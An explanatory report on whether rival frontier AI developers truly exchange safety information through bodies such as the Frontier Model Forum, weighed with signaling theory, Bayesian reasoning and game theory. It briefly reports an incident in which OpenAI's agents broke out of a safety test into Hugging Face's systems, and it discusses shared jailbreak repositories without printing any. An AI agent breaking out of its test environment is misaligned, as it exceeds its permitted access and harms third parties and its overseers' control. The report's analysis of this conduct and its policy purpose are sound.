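# Safety dialogues between rival AI developers: do they share information?

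## What these dialogues are and who takes part

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete for customers, staff and computing power, but they also have channels for discussing safety with each other. The best known is the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-funded non-profit that four of them founded in July 2023. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed an agreement to exchange information about the dangers of their models, and the FMF says they have since done so.

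The agreement itself is not public, but the Frontier Model Forum's web page *FMF Information Sharing* lists the kinds of information it covers: weaknesses in models, threats against them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Outsiders also cannot see what the members have sent each other, so it is hard to tell whether safety information really moves between rivals through such channels or whether the channels mainly show that the companies mean well. Both could be true of the same forum.

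Safeguards are measures that keep a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering what it produces. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should have prevented. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by building a biological weapon or attacking a computer network. One example is the Virology Capability Test, which tests models on practical laboratory problems in virology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists it among the research that the FMF helped to fund.

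### Standing dialogues and their neighbours

A standing safety dialogue is a regular meeting or permanent channel through which competing developers discuss safety. It has to continue after the occasion that brought them together. An engineer who finds a new jailbreak should already know whom to tell at the other companies, and under what rules. Many arrangements in the news look similar but don't meet this definition.

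Some dialogues take the form of joint statements. On 9 November 2026 the French presidency announced a common text on AI security, with Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the seven companies taking part. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the developers agreed to give notice of known risks, but the presidency's communiqué set no timetable or sanctions. A company can sign such a text without any further contact with its competitors. One-off projects involve closer cooperation. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models. Rivals may share a good deal of information during such a project, but the sharing stops when the project ends.

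A standards body writes rules and may check that companies follow them, but it need not pass findings between them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that it is modelled on FINRA, through which the American brokerage industry polices itself. FINRA answers to a federal regulator, but the AI body would start without government oversight, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. No launch was publicly known by early December.

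李's Chinese-language article *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* lists the intended tasks of that plan, which include supporting outside tests before a model's release, setting rules for how developers report incidents, and accrediting auditors. It also cites a sceptic who had taken part in the FMF's work and remarked that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry about a risk by setting up a new institution. That suspicion seems fair for any of these bodies, including the FMF.

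Talks with governments differ because the other party is not a competitor. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole, the FMF's executive director, told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that many frontier developers have their own voluntary channels to the American government, including one to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department. A company may give officials detailed information early, but its rivals learn nothing from it unless the officials pass it on.

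The line between a joint statement and a standing dialogue is not always clear. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, is on its face a joint statement in which the companies voluntarily promise internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. But the signatories also agreed to meet regularly on safety standards and best practices, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that this could prove the most important line in the document because of competition law. If the six do meet regularly among themselves, the Accord will have created another standing dialogue.

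The follow-up that the White House has made public is a meeting on 3 December, where six rival companies met with its officials rather than on their own. Judging by CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, they mostly discussed deadlines, such as hiring an external auditor by the end of the year.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* sets out three mandates: best practices and standards, the science of AI safety, and information sharing. The forum could publish technical reports and fund researchers for years without any member sharing a jailbreak with another. Evidence that it is active therefore does not show that rivals share information through it.

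### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has also tried to clarify what information is supposed to be shared, and with whom. Its brief of 12 May, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguishes three activities that people often confuse.

Information sharing is the ongoing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge. Parties usually both give and receive it, in anticipation of trouble. Incident reporting is formal notice to an authority that an event meeting a set definition has occurred. The law usually requires it, though a company can also report voluntarily. Incident response is the work of containing and recovering from an incident, done mostly by the affected company's own technical, legal and security staff.

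In July 2026, during a safety test, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and code. The last row of the table shows what each activity would look like in such a case. The examples are hypothetical and make no claim about what OpenAI did.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
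|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After the incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified the incident |
| Direction | Several ways | One way, typically from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, governments | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |
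| Example | OpenAI tells Anthropic and Google how the agents got out, so that they can check their own test environments | OpenAI notifies a government authority of the break-in | OpenAI stops the agents and closes their route out, while Hugging Face secures its systems |

The distinction matters because a company can do one of these things well and another not at all. Neither a prompt report to a regulator nor a frank blog post about the incident three weeks later would show whether Anthropic heard in time to act.

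In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) also argues that near misses and early warning signs generally belong in voluntary sharing channels rather than mandatory reports, and that taking part in a sharing forum should not itself trigger a duty to report. The argument is reasonable, because people admit less when each admission may bring in a regulator. It is also convenient for the companies that fund the FMF, since near misses are presumably far more common than reportable incidents, and the authorities would hear of them only if a company chose to disclose them. The argument may still be right, but outsiders would have to trust that the sharing happens.

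The FMF uses "information sharing" broadly, for exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. In his testimony, Meserole mentioned both what the FMF publishes on its website and a private channel. Only the private channel is directly relevant to whether rivals confide in each other, and it is not always clear which of the two a statement about the FMF's "sharing" refers to.

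### How the forums came about

The oldest of these bodies is the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft set up in 2016. It soon admitted universities and civil-society groups and worked on many questions about the use of AI in society. That breadth made it more a place for public discussion than one where a company would tell competitors the details of a flaw in its product.

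The FMF began much narrower. Anthropic (2023) published the founding announcement jointly with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on 26 July. It described a new industry body for the safe development of frontier models and welcomed other developers of such models that were willing to collaborate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose*, part of the founding text, names the Partnership on AI as an effort to support and build on. It also promises an advisory board with members from diverse backgrounds. The FMF's current description of its governance includes an executive director and an operating board of member-company representatives, but does not mention an advisory board.

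Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) on 20 May 2024, according to the forum's news list. A day later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks from their models and, in looser terms, to work toward sharing information. The signatories extended well beyond the FMF's members and included xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. But the commitments are a joint statement and gave the signatories no channel for sharing information.

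The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) announced its members' first signed information-sharing agreement on 28 March 2025, twenty months after its founders gave it the task of setting up secure ways to share information among companies, governments and others. Sharing under the agreement began as a pilot among members only. In February 2026 the FMF's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had used the agreement. etnet's *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) describes talks in a smaller group, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google holding repeated working-group meetings since July 2026 about a common standards body. OpenAI confirmed these talks on 15 September, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*.

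### Who is in and who is out

Meserole named the same six members in June 2026, and no seventh was publicly known by December. All six have signed the sharing agreement. He called it a "side agreement", which suggests that it is separate from membership and that a company outside the FMF could sign it. The FMF says it wants to try sharing with other frontier developers, but this was still a plan in the May 2026 brief.

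"Rivals" is also a slightly loose word for the six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). Microsoft holds a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested heavily in Anthropic. Some safety information would pass through those commercial ties even without the FMF, and an outsider could not easily tell whether a piece of information had been shared through the ties or through the forum.

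The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets the conditions for joining. A company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety and society, publish its guidelines for handling those risks, and show that its safety reviews may delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside evaluation of models and commit to three years of participation and funding.

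The Frontier Model Forum's capability requirement for members is lower than the word "frontier" suggests. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if, on a range of benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities, it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months. A developer nine months behind the leaders can meet this requirement, so it hardly explains on its own why so few companies are members. However, an applicant is also asking to join an organisation that its competitors oversee.

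xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is the most conspicuous absentee among the American developers. It signed at Seoul and it signed the White House Accord, so it has a seat wherever the Accord's regular meetings take place, if they take place. (The White House's list for the December meeting has SpaceX, another Musk company, where the Accord has xAI.) Neither signature puts it inside the FMF's private channel.

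Mistral, the leading French developer, is outside the FMF as well. It belongs to the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition for developing and sharing tools for AI safety and cyber defence, which Nvidia announced in July 2026 just after the Hugging Face break-in. More than thirty companies had joined at the launch (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*), and by October the alliance's website listed over a hundred (Tech.eu, 2026, *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance*). Those listed include Microsoft but not Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI.

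Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, was asked whether the alliance was only a symbolic gesture. He said that its success depended on the participants and pointed to how many there were. That number is weak evidence that the alliance is more than symbolic, because a hundred listed companies may share less information than two engineers who are in direct contact. Weatherford also said that Nvidia wanted to get ahead of the conversation in Washington about new AI laws. A coalition can serve that purpose even if its members share no information.

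No Chinese developer belongs to the FMF. The published criteria don't mention nationality, and several Chinese companies might qualify on capability. But members use the FMF to share threat intelligence, and they see some of these companies as a source of threats. In his testimony, Meserole warned about foreign rivals using adversarial distillation to speed up their own AI programmes. Adversarial distillation means training a model on the outputs of a rival's model, against the rival's terms of service, to copy its abilities. Meserole cited DeepSeek as a company accused of this. DeepSeek is unlikely to be admitted because the FMF's members regard it as a threat.

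Chinese developers have their own industry body, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which has close ties to a government research academy. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments through the alliance. These commitments are public promises, more like the Seoul text than the FMF's agreement, and are not evidence that any Chinese developer has passed a safety finding to a competitor.

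## How to tell real exchange from a signal of intent

Frontier developers often promise in public to share safety information. An exchange between rivals fulfills that promise if it meets four conditions. The information must be new to the recipient, specific enough to act on, and early enough to matter, and the recipient must change its conduct because of it, for example by fixing a weakness or delaying a release.

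The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) uses a similar standard. In its May 2026 brief, it asks for timely and actionable information and warns against "low-value noise", meaning material that arrives without context or clear relevance to the recipient's decisions.

Testing a reported problem is a change in conduct, if a small one, even when the recipient then leaves its model alone. Suppose Google sends Meta a jailbreak, Meta's engineers try it, and Meta's model refuses every time, so Meta changes nothing in the model. It would be odd to call this exchange symbolic, because Meta ran a test it would not otherwise have run and learned something about its own safeguards. A channel looks symbolic when the recipient gets many messages and looks into none of them.

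### Five hard cases

A briefing on a publicly available paper usually isn't real exchange, because it contains nothing new. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists a June 2026 brief on security practices for AI agents, and a member that presented it to the others would be telling them what they could download. But researchers leave a lot out of papers, such as failed attacks or the exact prompts they used. A briefing that covered those details could count, but only for the unpublished part.

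A repository of unpublished jailbreaks looks like much better evidence of real exchange. The Frontier Model Forum says that its members have exchanged such repositories. The prompts are specific and most are probably new to the recipient, but they may still be useless. A prompt that worked on last year's model may not work on any current one. Fifty recent prompts, each labeled with the model it defeated, could be more useful than ten thousand unlabeled ones. The recipient also has to test the prompts on its own models and fix what fails, so the size of the repository is a poor measure of the exchange.

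Joint letters are easier to judge. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) appeared on 2 December with the names of eight companies on it, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In two sentences, they supported the American government's call to move quickly to encryption that should withstand quantum computers. The letter may have influenced other organisations, but it gave the eight companies no new information about safety. Their staff had to talk to each other to agree on the text, and they may have shared something useful in the process. The letter is hardly evidence of that, since press officers and lawyers can agree on two sentences without involving engineers.

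A warning can still be useful after the sender has fixed the flaw in its own model. Suppose Anthropic finds that requests disguised in a certain way get past its filters, fixes the filters, and tells OpenAI a month later. The warning still helps if OpenAI's filters have the same weakness. One argument for fixing the flaw first is that if a company warns its rivals before then, more people know how to break its model while it is still vulnerable. The warning is useless only if OpenAI is no longer exposed when it arrives, or if attackers have already done the damage.

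In the last case, a rival's result confirms what the recipient already knew but still gives it new information. Anthropic and OpenAI reported in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If one company had told the other early on, the recipient would already have known that AI models could find such weaknesses. But it would have learned that a second team with different models had found such weaknesses too, which makes it more likely that hostile teams will as well and gives the recipient a reason to hurry.

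Both companies have moved up their own systems' switch to the new encryption, from several years out to the first half of 2027. But they do not say in the statement whether they told each other about their discoveries before drafting it, and they are withholding the exact dates of those discoveries. They had also reported the weaknesses to the American government and were consulting closely with it, so each may have hurried for reasons unrelated to the other. A confirming result can count as substantive exchange, but nobody outside these two companies can tell whether one shared such a result with the other in time to matter.

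### Cheap talk and costly signals

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) examines how one party can convince another of something the other cannot see, using the example of job applicants who know how able they are and employers who don't. Any applicant can claim to be able, so the claim is weak evidence. A degree can be stronger evidence, even if the applicant learned nothing useful while earning it, provided that able people find it easier to earn.

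His later chapter *Signaling, Screening, and Information* gives a simple version. Each year of education costs people in group 1 c₁ and people in the more able group 2 a smaller amount, c₂. Suppose employers pay a bonus of W to anyone with at least e years. Someone in group 2 will study for the bonus if c₂e is less than W, and someone in group 1 won't if c₁e is more than W. Any e between W/c₁ and W/c₂ therefore sorts the two groups. The sorting depends on the difference between the two costs, so an employer learns nothing from an expense that is equally heavy for everyone.

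Membership of a forum is weak evidence that a company shares information. The FMF's three-year commitment is unlikely to strain companies as large as its members. More importantly, a company that intends to share pays the same dues as one that only wants to be listed as a member.

Sharing an unflattering result with a rival is better evidence of real exchange than attending meetings. For example, a developer might tell its competitors that, in its own tests, its safeguards failed against one in five attempts to get help with a dangerous pathogen. The competitors could use that figure to win customers. A developer that wants better safeguards may still take the risk, because it may get advice or the rivals' own figures in return. One that joined for appearances has little reason to, since it could get the same reputation just by attending meetings.

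CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has applied the theory to AI. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if it backs down or fails to make good. It describes four ways of creating that price:

- Tying hands means making a commitment in front of an audience, such as a public promise to test models.
- Sunk costs are expenses built in from the start, such as a testing facility.
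- Instalment costs fall due over time, as with continuing verification.
- Reducible costs come up front, but the sender can recover them later. Investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret is an example.

A public promise to share information ties a company's hands only if the audience can see when the company breaks it. Because the exchange is confidential, a company that shared nothing for a year would probably face no public consequences. Its fellow members might notice, so the promise may bind it somewhat towards them. For everyone else, the promise is close to cheap talk, a statement that the speaker gives up nothing to make and the listener cannot check.

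Cheap talk can convey some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's, and shows that the sender will in effect report only a broad category into which the truth falls. To use invented numbers, suppose a developer knows how serious a flaw in its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A rival wants its response to match the true figure, but the developer wants that response to be 0.1 lower because alarm is bad for business.

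Precise reports cannot work here. If the rival believed them, the developer would understate each flaw, and the rival would learn to disbelieve the reports. The developer can still credibly call a flaw "minor" if it is below 0.7 and "serious" if it is above. The rival responds to the average of each range, 0.35 or 0.85. The developer wants a response 0.1 lower than the rival would choose if it knew the flaw's true severity. For a flaw at exactly 0.7, it wants 0.6, which is halfway between the two responses, so it gains nothing by choosing the wrong word. It prefers "minor" for lesser flaws and "serious" for worse ones, so it uses both words honestly. If the gap between the responses the two companies want grows from 0.1 to 0.25, even these two grades fail and the rival learns nothing.

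In the model, talk becomes more informative as the two parties' preferences become more similar. This suggests that rivals will speak more freely about a common opponent than about their own failures. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports the first kind of sharing, about attempts to copy the companies' models by adversarial distillation. That doesn't show that they are equally frank about weaknesses in their safeguards.

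A recipient doesn't have to rely on the sender's word when it can check what it receives. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts Crawford and Sobel's approach with models in which a sender can withhold information but cannot lie. A working jailbreak fits the latter models because the recipient can run it and see whether it works. A company's assurance that it has strengthened its safeguards gives the recipient nothing to test.

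### What a signal can still be good for

A dialogue that passes little information may still be useful. CSET gives the example of the direct line to Moscow that the United States set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Such a line is valuable mostly because it is available in a crisis. A forum whose meetings yield little could be valuable in the same way if its members know whom to call. In its May brief, the FMF argues that organisations respond better to incidents if they already have relationships with the outside parties they will need.

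The warnings about encryption show how quickly companies may need such contacts. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which cryptocurrencies plunged and seemingly mixed messages from government and industry left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was. On the Saturday, OpenAI, Anthropic and the American administration issued coordinated statements to calm people. The two competitors had agreed on a common text about a sensitive discovery, which is easier for people who already know each other. Whether they knew each other through the FMF or from elsewhere is not public. They may have coordinated only what to tell the public, without exchanging any findings.

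Almost any forum can be defended as a way to build trust, because no one can tell whether it has produced useful contacts until a crisis comes. The prospect of building trust is a reason to keep a quiet forum going, but it isn't evidence that the participants are sharing information.

### Why a working channel can look empty

If a forum's web page says that members share information securely and in confidence, an outsider still cannot tell how much they share, if anything. The same statement could come from a forum where engineers at rival companies exchange new jailbreaks every week and repair their models accordingly, or from one where a few policy staff meet every quarter and nobody sends anything.

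Developers have good reason to keep these exchanges secret, because publishing working jailbreaks would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. But the secrecy also hides the effects of the exchanges. When a developer fixes a weakness after a tip from a rival, its users see the same update they would have seen if its own staff had found the problem. And when no disaster happens, nobody can tell which warning, if any, prevented it.

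The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy organisation that grades AI companies on safety, described the scope of the Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) information-sharing agreement but noted that details of its implementation and use were unclear. The FMF has since stated that its members use the agreement, but it has published no figures that would let outside assessors judge how much.

A forum's silence is weaker evidence of failure than silence in many other settings, because even a forum that worked perfectly would have a legitimate reason to keep quiet. By contrast, if a car seller could easily prove that a car was sound and chose not to, a buyer would assume it was faulty.

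### How far evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how much a piece of evidence is worth. One starts with the odds that a forum is substantive rather than symbolic, and multiplies them by a ratio:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the forum is substantive ÷ chance of it if the forum is symbolic)

The numbers in this example are invented to show the method and are not estimates about the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) or any other body. Suppose an observer thinks a forum is 50% likely to be substantive rather than symbolic, then reads a general announcement that its members have agreed to share information, such as the FMF's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Suppose also that a substantive forum has a 95% chance of publishing such an announcement, and a symbolic forum has a 90% chance because its purpose is good publicity.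 The ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so the observer's belief that the forum is substantive rises from 50% to about 51%.

The observer might instead find a checkable artefact, such as test questions that one company says it built from a rival's unpublished findings, and the rival might confirm this. A substantive forum might produce such evidence 50% of the time, and a symbolic one only 5% of the time. That likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the observer's belief that the forum is substantive from 50% to about 91%.

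The same rule applies when the observer looks for an artefact and finds none. The table also includes that result, as well as two forums that are more secretive and rarely release anything.

| What the observer finds | Chance if substantive | Chance if symbolic | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| General announcement | 95% | 90% | 51% |
| Checkable artefact | 50% | 5% | 91% |
| No artefact | 50% | 95% | 34% |
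| Checkable artefact, secretive forums | 10% | 1% | 91% |
| No artefact, secretive forums | 90% | 99% | 48% |

If a forum is very confidential, an observer who finds no evidence of information sharing should barely change their estimate of whether it happens, because secrecy would probably hide that evidence anyway. A single good artefact of sharing should still raise the estimate a lot, since secrecy doesn't make it less convincing.

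Repeated announcements add little evidence of real exchange. Four fully independent announcements, each with a likelihood ratio of 95/90, would together raise the probability of exchange from 50% to only about 55%. Announcements from one organisation about one agreement are not independent, so their actual effect is smaller.

How far an artefact raises belief depends heavily on how hard it is to fake. If a symbolic forum could stage one convincing artefact in a quarter of cases, the ratio would drop from 10 to 2 and belief would reach only 67%. Observers should therefore ask how easily a forum could have produced any piece of evidence without real exchange.

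### Evidence ranked by weight

With that question in mind, the evidence that an outsider might come across ranks roughly as follows, from the most weight to the least.

1. Named artefacts: a dataset, a test or an attack that a company identifies as coming from a rival and that others can examine. These are hard to produce unless something really passed between the companies. The FMF's public briefs have names and dates, but they count here only if someone can trace them to material that members shared.
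2. Fixes credited to a rival, as when a developer writes that it closed a weakness after a competitor reported it. Such a credit speaks directly to a change in conduct, and the developer has to admit that it missed the problem. Outsiders can seldom examine the fix itself.
3. Dated notifications, in which a company states on what day it told which competitor about what. The competitor can contradict a false date, so inventing one is risky. A date helps to show that a warning was timely, though the recipient may still have ignored it.
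4. Counts of exchanges, such as the number of reports sent in a year. A forum can inflate these with trivial messages, but a count of zero would be hard to explain away.
5. Outside audit. An auditor who inspected the channel itself would belong near the top of this list. The audits announced so far have a different subject. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes deep access for four independent evaluators to OpenAI's models and safeguards, and mentions no check on what OpenAI tells its competitors. The auditors that signatories of the White House Accord have agreed to hire will likewise monitor the safety of models, according to CNA.
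6. General assurances that companies are sharing or working together. In September 2026 OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, told reporters that his company was cooperating with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, but gave no details of what the cooperation contained, as InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) reports. An assurance to Congress deserves somewhat more weight, because knowingly false statements there can be a crime. But when Meserole testified that the FMF had successfully established a sharing mechanism, his words would have been just as true of a mechanism that its members hardly used.

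## Why a competitor would share or withhold

AI companies benefit from the safety information their rivals share. Sharing their own also helps those rivals, so each company would most like to receive everything and send nothing. If they all act on that preference, no information is shared, even if their forum has a signed agreement and a secure channel.

### A two-firm example

Suppose that Anthropic and Google each find one new jailbreak a month and decide whether to tell the other. The company that receives a report gains 10, because it can fix its model before attackers find the weakness. The sender loses 4, partly because sending the report takes engineers' time and partly because a safer model makes its rival stronger. All the numbers in this example are invented.

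| | Google shares | Google withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic shares | 6 each | Anthropic −4, Google 10 |
| Anthropic withholds | Anthropic 10, Google −4 | 0 each |

Anthropic is better off by 4 if it withholds, whatever Google does, and the same is true for Google. If they deal with each other only once, both withhold and get nothing, although each would have got 6 if both had shared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

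In a standing dialogue the two companies meet repeatedly, so a company that withholds now can lose gains later. Suppose each company shares until it finds that the other has withheld, then stops for good. Let the discount factor d be today's value of a gain of 1 next month. Sharing every month is worth 6 + 6d + 6d² + …, which equals 6/(1 − d). Withholding brings 10 this month and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good when 6/(1 − d) ≥ 10, or d ≥ 0.4.

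The discount factor, d, reflects both impatience and the chance that the sharing will end before the next month. If only that chance mattered, a d of 0.9 would mean the companies expect about ten rounds in all, and a d of 0.5 would mean two.

So far each company always notices when the other withholds. In reality silence is ambiguous: if Anthropic hears nothing from Google in March, Google may have found no jailbreak or may have kept one to itself. Let q be the chance, each month, that withholding comes to light. A company that withholds until the other notices can expect 10/(1 − d(1 − q)) in total. Sharing is worth at least as much when

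q ≥ (2/3) × (1 − d)/d

At d = 0.9, q only has to be about 7%, so companies that expect a long relationship can keep sharing even though a withholder would typically go undetected for more than a year. A 7% chance of discovery each month seems plausible, because staff change employers and outside researchers publish the same flaws. At d = 0.5, q has to be 67%, which is hard to imagine when silence has an innocent explanation.

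Slow discovery has a similar effect to unlikely discovery. Suppose discovery is certain but takes k months. The withholder collects 10 in each of those months, and sharing holds only if d^k is at least 0.4. The longest delay at which sharing holds is eight months when d = 0.9 and one month when d = 0.5.

A company has less reason to share if it thinks the race to build the most capable AI will end soon. A firm that expects a decisive lead by the summer has little to lose if its rivals stop sharing in the autumn. If both companies knew which month would be the last, neither would share in that month, so neither could punish withholding in the month before by threatening to stop. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so they would never share, even if they could detect all withholding. Real companies don't know when the race will end, but one that privately expects it to end soon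 has a reason to stop sharing before its rivals suspect anything.

The FMF has six members rather than two. If one report could help each of the other five, sharing still lowers a member's payoff by 4, but the member receives up to 50 from the others and would lose all of it if they stopped sharing with it. The lowest workable d then falls from 0.4 to 0.08. This drop overstates the advantage of a larger group, because several members will often find the same jailbreak and a member that shares nothing is easier to overlook among six.

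### When a rival's safety is worth something

A serious accident at one developer could also hurt the others, through restrictions on the whole industry, lost public trust or the physical harm itself. The example so far leaves this out and treats a safer rival only as a stronger competitor. Suppose each company gains 5 when its rival becomes safer. A company that shares then loses 4 and gains 5, so it does better by sharing whatever the other company does. If both share, each gets 11, while a company that withheld when the other shared would get 10. The companies would share even if they met only once, without anyone having to detect withholding or threaten to punish it.

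A smaller benefit from a rival's safety also helps. If that benefit is 3, the net loss from sharing falls from 4 to 1. The lowest workable d drops to 0.1, and at d = 0.5 the chance of noticing needs to be only 11% instead of 67%. So companies with a modest stake in each other's safety may need only light monitoring.

The benefit of sharing depends on the report making the rival safer on balance. A company that learns how to close a weakness might respond by releasing a stronger model sooner. Economists call this risk compensation. If Google expected Anthropic to do this, the benefit of 5 would shrink and could become a loss.

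Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, made a broader case that developers can cooperate, and named five conditions that favour it. Four of them correspond to numbers in the table above:

- Shared upside is what both companies gain by cooperating, here 6 each.
- Shared downside is how badly both do if neither cooperates, here 0 each.
- Low exposure means that a company loses little by cooperating alone. Here it loses 4.
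- Low advantage means that a company gains little by letting the other cooperate alone. Here it gains 4, the difference between 10 and 6.

The fifth condition is high trust, or confidence that the other side will cooperate. Trust matters in repeated play, where sharing is worthwhile only if the rival is likely to keep sharing too. In the one-off game, it gives a company no reason to share, because a company that is certain its rival will share still gains 4 by withholding.

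Askell and colleagues also argued that people misjudge these conditions by focusing on relative instead of absolute gains, or by overestimating how much the parties' interests conflict, and that correcting these mistakes would make cooperation more likely. That seems right where the conflict is imaginary, but a company that would lose a large customer to the rival it had helped is not mistaken about the conflict.

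### What economists found in ordinary markets

Since the 1980s, economists have studied when competitors would share what they know, usually about demand or costs. Their answer depends on how the firms compete, as another invented example shows. Two firms sell similar products that cost nothing to make. Demand, written a, is equally likely to be 60 or 120, and only one firm knows which.

In quantity competition, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price is *a* minus their total output. In price competition, each firm sets its own price and sells *a* minus its own price plus half its rival's price. The table gives the informed firm's average profit.

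| | It tells its rival | It keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity competition | 1,000 | 1,125 |
| Price competition | 4,000 | 3,825 |

When demand is strong, a firm that competes on quantity wants to expand. If its rival also knows that demand is strong, the rival expands too, and the price falls. A firm that competes on price wants its rival to know that demand is strong, because the rival will then charge more and lose some customers to the firm.

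Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*, proved this result for two firms whose products are substitutes, and showed that it reverses when the products are complements, which customers buy together. Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied firms that compete on quantity and can choose how much of their information to reveal. She found that they share nothing, no matter how closely their private information about demand agrees.

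A year later Gal-Or (1986), in *Information Transmission*, replaced uncertainty about common demand with uncertainty about each firm's own costs, and the incentives reversed, so that firms competing on quantity share and firms competing on price conceal. A low-cost firm competing on quantity wants its rival to know its costs, because the rival will expect it to produce a lot and will cut back. Li (1985), in *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing*, likewise found that firms competing on quantity reveal everything about facts specific to themselves and nothing about facts common to all. *A General Model of Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (1993) reconciles these results in one theory, with nearly all of the earlier models as special cases.

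Li's result doesn't show that AI developers will be open about their own safety failures. In these models, the only effect of sharing information is that a competitor adjusts its output or price, whereas news of a safety failure can also reach customers, regulators and courts. AI developers' choices can still be analyzed the same way, by asking what the recipient will do with the information and whether that helps or hurts the sender. If Google uses a jailbreak report from Anthropic to repair its model, Anthropic suffers only to the extent that customers choose between the two on safety.

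The rules for who receives shared information may matter less than one would expect. Kirby (1988) distinguished arrangements in which every firm receives all the pooled information, however little it contributed, from arrangements in which firms get only as much as they give. In the models she reviewed, a comparison between full sharing and no sharing gave the same result under both. So reciprocity alone may not persuade a firm to join if sharing everything would leave it worse off than sharing nothing.

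Research on computer security is closer to the AI case. The American government encouraged industries to set up Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, where companies that may compete with each other exchange warnings about attacks. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) analysed the economics of such sharing in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*. According to *A Strategic Analysis of Information Sharing Among Cyber Hackers*, they found that sharing can improve security, but that firms may also free-ride on each other and invest too little. In AI, Meta might employ fewer people to look for jailbreaks because it expects Google and OpenAI to share the ones they find. If every company did the same, they would soon have few jailbreaks to share, even if the channel for sharing them worked well.

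Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, were more optimistic. In their model, sharing and spending on security reinforce each other, and sharing is worth more when the firms' products are closer substitutes. The pricing example suggests why this could be true even though close competitors have the most to fear from helping each other. A rival whose product has become more secure, and so more attractive, has less need to cut its price, and a rival's price cut hurts a firm most when customers can easily switch.

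This may apply only partly to frontier developers. They sell similar products to the same customers, the condition Gal-Or and Ghose describe, but they also race to build the next model. A rival that has saved time or money on safety can spend it on that race instead of keeping its prices up.

### Races in which knowledge can be dangerous

A company might also withhold information because sharing it would make everyone less safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so choosing more safety puts a team at a disadvantage. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

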